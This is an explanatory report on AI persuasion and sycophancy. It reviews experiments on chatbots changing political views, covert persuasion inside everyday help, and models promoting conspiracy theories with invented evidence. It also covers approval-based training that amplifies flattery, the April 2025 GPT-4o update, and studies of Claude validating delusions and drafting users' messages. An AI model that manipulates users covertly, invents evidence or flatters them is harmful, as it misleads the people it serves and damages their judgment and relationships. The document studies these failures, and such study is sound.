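An assistant can favour one side without anyone intending it, as GPT-4o may have done in its history summaries. Researchers have also tested assistants told to change people's political views, either by arguing openly or by slipping remarks into ordinary help. The hidden remarks barely changed opinions, while the open arguments changed them a lot, though much of that effect faded within months.

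### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest tests, which used 19 models. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated it again. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on average. The 76,977 responses covered 707 issues, enough to compare what makes one model more persuasive than another.

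Size made a modest difference. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Using personal information, such as the user's age, party and existing opinion, added only 0.4 points.

The researchers also used post-training to make models more persuasive. At each turn the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models, but much less for commercial ones. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points compared with telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Post-training raised persuasiveness by at most 51%, and prompting by at most 27%.

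Whoever does the post-training or writes the system prompt therefore has more influence than someone who only owns a larger model or a file of user profiles. But the profiles contained opinions and demographic facts, not private fears like the one the pension provider exploited in the invented example.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

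Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that this instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but made the other three models they tested slightly more persuasive. They also compared chatbots with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3.

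### AI against debaters and canvassers

A skilled person who can reply is harder to out-persuade than a video. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The team also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Participants talked by text and didn't know whether their partner was human.

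| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

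Speed explains much of the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds.

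Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. An argument built on invented facts doesn't count as persuasion under the definitions used here, because nobody can properly weigh it.

Another experiment measured actions as well as opinions. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. People may be more careful with larger sums.

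Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

### Conspiracy theories and the instruction to be accurate

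A persuader who tells the truth may have little advantage over one who doesn't if people can't spot false claims during a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

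The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Share of claims false when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
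| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them, and its ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. Instructing it to use only accurate information reduced its effect when promoting theories by roughly two-thirds, but left its effect when debunking them almost unchanged. With this instruction, the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

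The model could still do harm, however. Most of the claims it made for conspiracy theories were accurate even without the instruction, and a model can mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

An accuracy rule also depends on the deployer, who can leave it out of the system prompt to mislead users. Training can be harder to bypass. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build in resistance that a deployer's instructions don't easily remove, but most of the developers tested had not done so.

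After the earlier promotion experiments, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside experiments, people don't usually get a correction right after a chatbot tells them something false.

Requiring accuracy is a weaker safeguard against political influence than these results suggest. The theories were mostly false, so a model limited to accurate claims could say little in their favor. But both sides of the minimum wage debate can cite plenty of true statements, and an accuracy rule wouldn't stop an assistant from giving only those that support one side.

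### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In all of these experiments, people sat down for a conversation that researchers had designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The stealth group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
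- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The open group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Stealth persuasion means arguing for a view while helping a user with an ordinary task, without telling them that the aim is to persuade them. It counts as manipulation rather than persuasion under the definitions used here, even when each argument is sound, because the user can't take the hidden aim into account.

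The chatbot discussed the policy only when the topic came up, so users controlled how much persuasion they received. Someone who asked only about recipes and spreadsheets could go eight weeks without seeing an argument about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's attitudes toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

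The 21 points and the 10 points in the *Science* experiments measure different things, so the first effect isn't necessarily twice as large. A two-way question measures how many people switch sides, and someone near the middle can switch after a small change in opinion. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, then 0.36 SD is 9 points, close to the 10 points in the *Science* experiments. The stealth effect would be less than 1 point.

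The true effect may also have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and two random groups that large will typically differ by around 0.04 SD by chance. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions makes the comparison more precise, but probably not precise enough to distinguish 0.034 SD from zero. By the same rough calculation, the true effect could be as high as 0.1 SD, which is still less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

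### Why the hidden arguments did so little

One possible reason is that few people encountered the hidden arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. If only one user in ten ever raised the policy, and the hidden arguments shifted those users' views as much as an open conversation would, the average effect across the whole group would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what the experiment found. But if everyone encountered the arguments every week, the same average would mean that the arguments had little effect on the people who saw them.

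If stealth persuasion had a small average effect only because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, it would be strong on any subject that they constantly ask about. Few Americans in Pew's survey used chatbots to follow the news, so many participants quite possibly never mentioned the policy.

Some members of the control group, who also used a chatbot for eight weeks, must have raised the policy too. Comparing them with the people in the stealth group who raised it, starting from the first time each person did so, would show how strongly the arguments affected people who encountered them. Comparing talkative and quiet users within the stealth group wouldn't work, because people who often discuss economics may hold firmer opinions.

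The hidden arguments may also have been weaker. A chatbot helping with a household budget can't add 37 claims about tax policy without revealing that it is trying to persuade. But short arguments can still be persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, a single 200-word message moved opinions by 6 to 7 points. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations against conspiracy beliefs, a model told to keep its replies short used about half as many words and still reduced belief by 13.8 points. Only removing the facts and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect. If the hidden remarks were short and also contained little evidence, that could explain much of the result.

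Users may also have skipped over the remarks, since someone who asks for a budget to be checked reads the reply to learn about the budget. The hidden slant in the Cornell autocomplete experiments did shift opinions, but participants saw it while writing about the same topic. That suggests hidden influence can work when the user is already thinking about the subject.

Concealment itself probably doesn't explain the weak result. In *Just the Facts*, belief still fell by 11.6 points when the model wasn't told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. People also don't seem to discount arguments much when they know the source. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. Support shifted by nearly 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

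However, an assistant seems to need some push in one direction to change people's opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect. By contrast, in the studies of slanted summaries, a default text did seem to move readers slightly.

The gap between 1 and 21 points may be smaller in the long run. The open conversation came last, so its effect was probably fresh when the researchers measured it, whereas an argument from the second week had more than a month to fade. If the 21 points faded as fast as the AI's effect did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 3 would remain after several months. A stealth chatbot could keep repeating its arguments, but nobody has shown that repetition would build up a larger effect,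 and it didn't over the eight weeks of this experiment.

Exposure and attention seem to me the likeliest causes, but these experiments can't divide the blame between them.

### A one-point shift across 100 million users

With a popular assistant, even a one-point shift could involve a lot of people. If a developer gave 100 million users the same treatment as the stealth group, and 1% of them changed their answer on a policy, that would be a million people. The treatment itself would require only a few lines in a system prompt.

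The sum depends on several assumptions, including that everyone was persuaded in the same direction. That assumption fails because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed some people one way and some the other. A developer that wanted to build support for a policy could win over only those who didn't already support it. If half the users did, the total would fall from a million to 500,000.

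An assistant that leaned towards each user's own side would change the total even less, because its effects on the two sides would largely cancel out. Real assistants can lean this way. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the Princeton team repeated its audit with 167 users a week after the US midterms. Answers that drew on memory again leaned slightly towards the user's party, though this time the lean could have been due to chance. Such a slant might make both sides more certain without giving either more supporters.

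The size of the shift is also uncertain. The developer would gain nobody if the true effect were zero, while an effect of 0.1 SD would mean a shift of roughly 3 points and a gain of about 1.5 million of the 50 million users who started out unconvinced. Both figures assume that the 100 million users would raise the subject as often as the participants did and that no rival assistant would be arguing the other way.

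People who change their opinion on a policy may also still vote the same way. If one in twenty of the 500,000 people persuaded switched parties, 25,000 votes would change across the whole country. That would make no difference in most elections, but it could decide a very close one if enough of those voters lived where the race was tight.

Finally, the developer would have to keep the instruction secret, which is easy with 3,160 people for eight weeks but harder with 100 million users. Any employee who saw the system prompt could leak it, and outsiders could ask the same question from many accounts and check the answers for political bias.

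The estimate of a million is therefore generous, but a small effect may still be valuable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, yet campaigns still pay for advertising.

### Two readings of the gap between experiments and elections

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument using evidence from the 2026 midterms. Like Simon, he stresses how hard it is to get people's attention outside an experiment. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied.

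CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which about one American in 25 changed their stated vote after talking to a partisan chatbot. If Vector's conversations worked equally well, they changed about 1,400 voting intentions, or one for every 2,100 texts. About a third of the effect in the experiment remained a month later. If Vector's effect faded at the same rate, fewer than 500 of those changes would have lasted that long.

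Reaching people also uses up much of the money that AI saves, so chatbots make persuasion cheaper without transforming campaigning. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Those advertisements were mostly doctored or absurd images and videos, not conversations, so their failure is little evidence about chatbots. A four-point swing to the Democrats could also hide a smaller effect in the Republicans' favor.

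Foreign influence campaigns also seem to have struggled to find an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. But the article quotes a political scientist who warns that some operations may have gone unnoticed, and the successful ones would be the hardest to find.

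On the other reading, the experiments measure a real ability to persuade that has not yet reached many people. In the field experiment, the open conversation moved people by 21 points after they had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, so the ability persisted outside a one-off survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour, although a later paper from the same research group notes that the conversations richest in information, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to act.

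Getting attention is also mainly a problem for outsiders. A campaign has to text millions of strangers, but the developer of a popular assistant already has users who ask it questions, some of them political. In the Princeton team's second audit, participants asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for, given a priority such as childcare costs. It named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, which it had almost never done before the election. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this change, but the result shows that how often an assistant recommends a candidate can change within days.

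The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Chatbots can strongly influence people who spend ten minutes arguing with them about politics, but most people never do. Political remarks added to help with other tasks are much less persuasive. The field experiment is good evidence that an assistant could not quietly change a whole population's views through such remarks, at least on one economic policy over eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a voter who asks an assistant which candidate to choose and gets a slanted answer, because that voter is already giving the question the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

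## Flattery and dependence: the GPT-4o update and a study of 1.5 million conversations

A sycophantic assistant takes the side of whoever is using it, unlike the chatbots in the political experiments, which argued for the side researchers chose. It may accept a false claim, praise a weak business plan, or assure someone in a family quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Developers mostly try to prevent this, but a common way of training assistants can produce it by accident.

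### How training on approval produces agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training that relies on people's ratings. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. If they pick the answer that agrees with the user slightly too often, their choices contain a bias towards agreement.
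2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means about 55%.
3. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

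The last step can greatly amplify a small bias. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time before this training, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, weak training (β = 1) raises the rate of agreement to 34%. Stronger training on the same preferences raises it to 54% (β = 5) or 76% (β = 10).

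The result also depends on how strongly the model favored one answer before training. If it had agreed with a false belief 1% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise that to only 2.7%. Flattery should therefore grow most on questions where the untrained model could have either agreed or disagreed, which probably include most personal quarrels.

Training makes an assistant less likely to agree with false beliefs when raters reward corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement with a false belief above correction on many but not all prompts, and that the gap between the two scores predicted whether the assistant came to agree more or less.

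### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality more intuitive. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Within days, OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

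OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that separates the effects of the changes.

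OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, but user approval had also helped train the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose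 between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

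OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain even subtle updates publicly. The promise about blocking launches matters most because it addresses the decision that failed, but outsiders can't see how often the company keeps it. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, which would give people more control but let those who enjoy flattery ask for it.

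### Sycophancy in 2026 models

A year later, sycophancy was still common in conversations about some subjects. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, from which Anthropic selected those where people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

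The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. An assistant has few facts to check an opinion against on these subjects, so the pattern fits the prediction that flattery increases where a model could give either answer.

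Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic used what it had learned to write new training data, and Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects. If Opus 4.6 was typical of the models in the sample, about one in eight of Opus 4.7's relationship conversations would still contain flattery. The figures cover only Claude and depend on Anthropic's definition, so they can't show whether rival assistants flatter more or less.

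### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so these rates describe an older generation of models than the Claude figures do.

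Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done.

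| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" (7-point scale) | Change in willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like replies | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. The effect was smallest in real disputes, perhaps because people already held firm views about their own lives, but a single conversation still influenced them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

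Neither a friendlier tone nor labeling a reply as AI-written made a clear difference to these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. As with biased autocomplete, knowing about the source did little to protect people from its influence.

The experiments had no neutral group because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and some participants may have apologised only because a chatbot had scolded them. In the real disputes, nobody knew who had behaved badly, so a person who refused to apologise may have been right. The experiments measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they don't show how many relationships suffered.

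The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is one reason for the effect. If so, an assistant could help just by asking the user what the other person would say.

### Three kinds of distortion in 1.5 million conversations

In these experiments, researchers decided what people would discuss and how the chatbot would respond. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, and one co-author is at the University of Toronto.

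The team looked for conversations that could leave someone "disempowered", a term it used for three kinds of distortion. Its example is a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- Reality distortion makes a person's beliefs less accurate. The resident might come to think that the forest is worthless scrub when it contains endangered species.
- Value judgment distortion replaces the person's own values with others. The resident knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the conversation pressures them into ranking economic growth above it.
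- Action distortion leads to actions that don't fit the person's values. The resident still wants to protect the forest but submits a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that fails to express this.

Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, which groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read individual users' chats. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

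Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but assistants have many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that its users and answers resemble Claude's, which may not be true.

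The cases were most common in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use. The average over all conversations is therefore much lower than the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly to talk about their marriage.

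In the conversations with potential to distort beliefs, Claude endorsed what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. In some severe cases it treated technical glitches and chance events as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". When users let Claude make value judgments for them, it typically judged people it knew only from the user's description, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". When they let it decide how to act, it wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first.

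Users nearly always asked for these things, such as a judgment on whether they were wrong or advice on what to write, and they rarely objected to the reply. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, since an assistant can write someone's break-up message without flattering them.

### Potential for harm and signs of harm

The rates measure how often conversations could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and most of those conversations may have done no damage. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a patient relying on a doctor, who has great power over what the patient believes and does but harms the patient only if they use that power badly. A person who struggles with words may also find that a scripted message expresses exactly what they meant.

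The team looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. It found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could push the figures up. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,100, it would produce as many cases of distorted beliefs as the team found. The researchers report that it came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

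Anthropic was also studying its own product. It supplied the conversations, helped write the definitions, and used its own models to judge its models' answers. The results don't make Claude look good, and the team published its classification instructions so that other developers could repeat the study. But outsiders still can't check the ratings against the conversations, which are private.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team can't say why, but the models may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

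### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Sharma and colleagues also found severe signs of emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and of dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Some of these users said they couldn't get through the day without the assistant. Single conversations can't show whether chatbots make people dependent or whether people who are already isolated turn to chatbots.

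Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came closer to an answer with a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

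In the trial, the engaging voice led to the least dependence at the same amount of daily use. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent than people using text, and those with the neutral voice ended up 0.07 points less dependent than people using text. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones but slightly more loneliness. All of these differences are tiny.

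Comparing people at equal use could also hide one way the engaging voice increases dependence. People with that voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If longer conversations increase dependence, the voice could increase it by keeping people talking.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less without one causing the other.

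Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the drop could reflect the season or the holidays. The trial is good evidence that choosing text or voice matters little at five minutes a day, but it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it. It is even less informative about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

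### Why user satisfaction is a poor check

Sycophancy can influence millions of people without anyone intending it. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. Raters and users chose answers they liked, and staff added those choices to the training. Each step seemed reasonable. The direction of the influence then depends on the user. If two partners separately ask a sycophantic assistant about the same argument, it may tell each that the other is at fault. Similarly, a chatbot gave the offices of two German politicians opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

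Even if nobody at OpenAI wanted the flattery, the company was responsible for the training signals it chose and for releasing the update despite its testers' doubts.

People tend to like flattery, so companies may not be able to rely on customers to reject a flattering assistant the way they often reject a bad product. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They were also about 13% more willing to return to a flattering adviser and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer that makes its assistant more critical may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

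Claude's users showed a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. The study compared different conversations, so this doesn't show the same people changing their minds. Part of the difference is also unsurprising, since expressions of regret were among the signs the study looked for. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. A user who believes that an assistant has uncovered a plot against them, for example, has reason to be grateful.

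Companies can train a reward model on more than users' approval, but this may not be enough to prevent distorting answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to support distortion as answers picked at random. Unlike users, the reward model didn't much favour such answers, but it didn't select against them either.

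Users can still catch blatant flattery, as their complaints about GPT-4o showed. But that change was sudden, so they could easily compare the new version with the old one. They would have had no such comparison if the model had always flattered them a little.

In its first response, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected weeks later might reveal messages that people regretted sending, but would probably miss false beliefs they still held. Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require audits before release using tests like theirs. These tests compare the assistant's answers with the judgment of people who have no stake in the dispute, so they don't depend on whether the user is pleased.

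Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training itself. Their method lowers the score of agreeing answers just enough to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common, and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. The developer first has to know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for a mistaken calculation or a medical myth, but much harder for a quarrel, because the assistant has heard from only one of the people involved.

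## Break reminders and crisis responses: where care ends and manipulation begins

Besides trying to make assistants less flattering, developers have added features to protect people who chat for hours or are in distress. These features also influence users. A pop-up that suggests a break and a companion app's plea not to leave are both meant to change what the user does next.

### What ChatGPT does for users in distress

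OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. During a long session, users see a pop-up saying they have been chatting a while and asking whether this is a good time to stop. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a version with the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it does track whether they return each day, week or month, and taking a break has little effect on that measure if the user comes back the next day.

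The evidence that long use makes people dependent is weak, but long conversations can make crisis responses less reliable. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a helpline. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that this training can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give the right number when someone first mentions suicide, then give a dangerous answer many messages later.

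OpenAI next announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety rules more consistently.

OpenAI added two more measures in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one, which lets an adult user name a friend or relative for the company to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be alerted, and trained staff review the case before OpenAI sends anything. The alert gives the general reason but does not include a transcript.

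The other, less visible measure is "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, the notes improved ChatGPT's safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't explain in the announcement whether users can read or correct them.

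In May 2026, OpenAI still listed break suggestions and helpline referrals among its safeguards. It didn't list switching models, which it had described as a test, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still does this.

### How much the answers improved, and who judged them

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week and how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced bad answers.

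| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad answers in real use | Fall found by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
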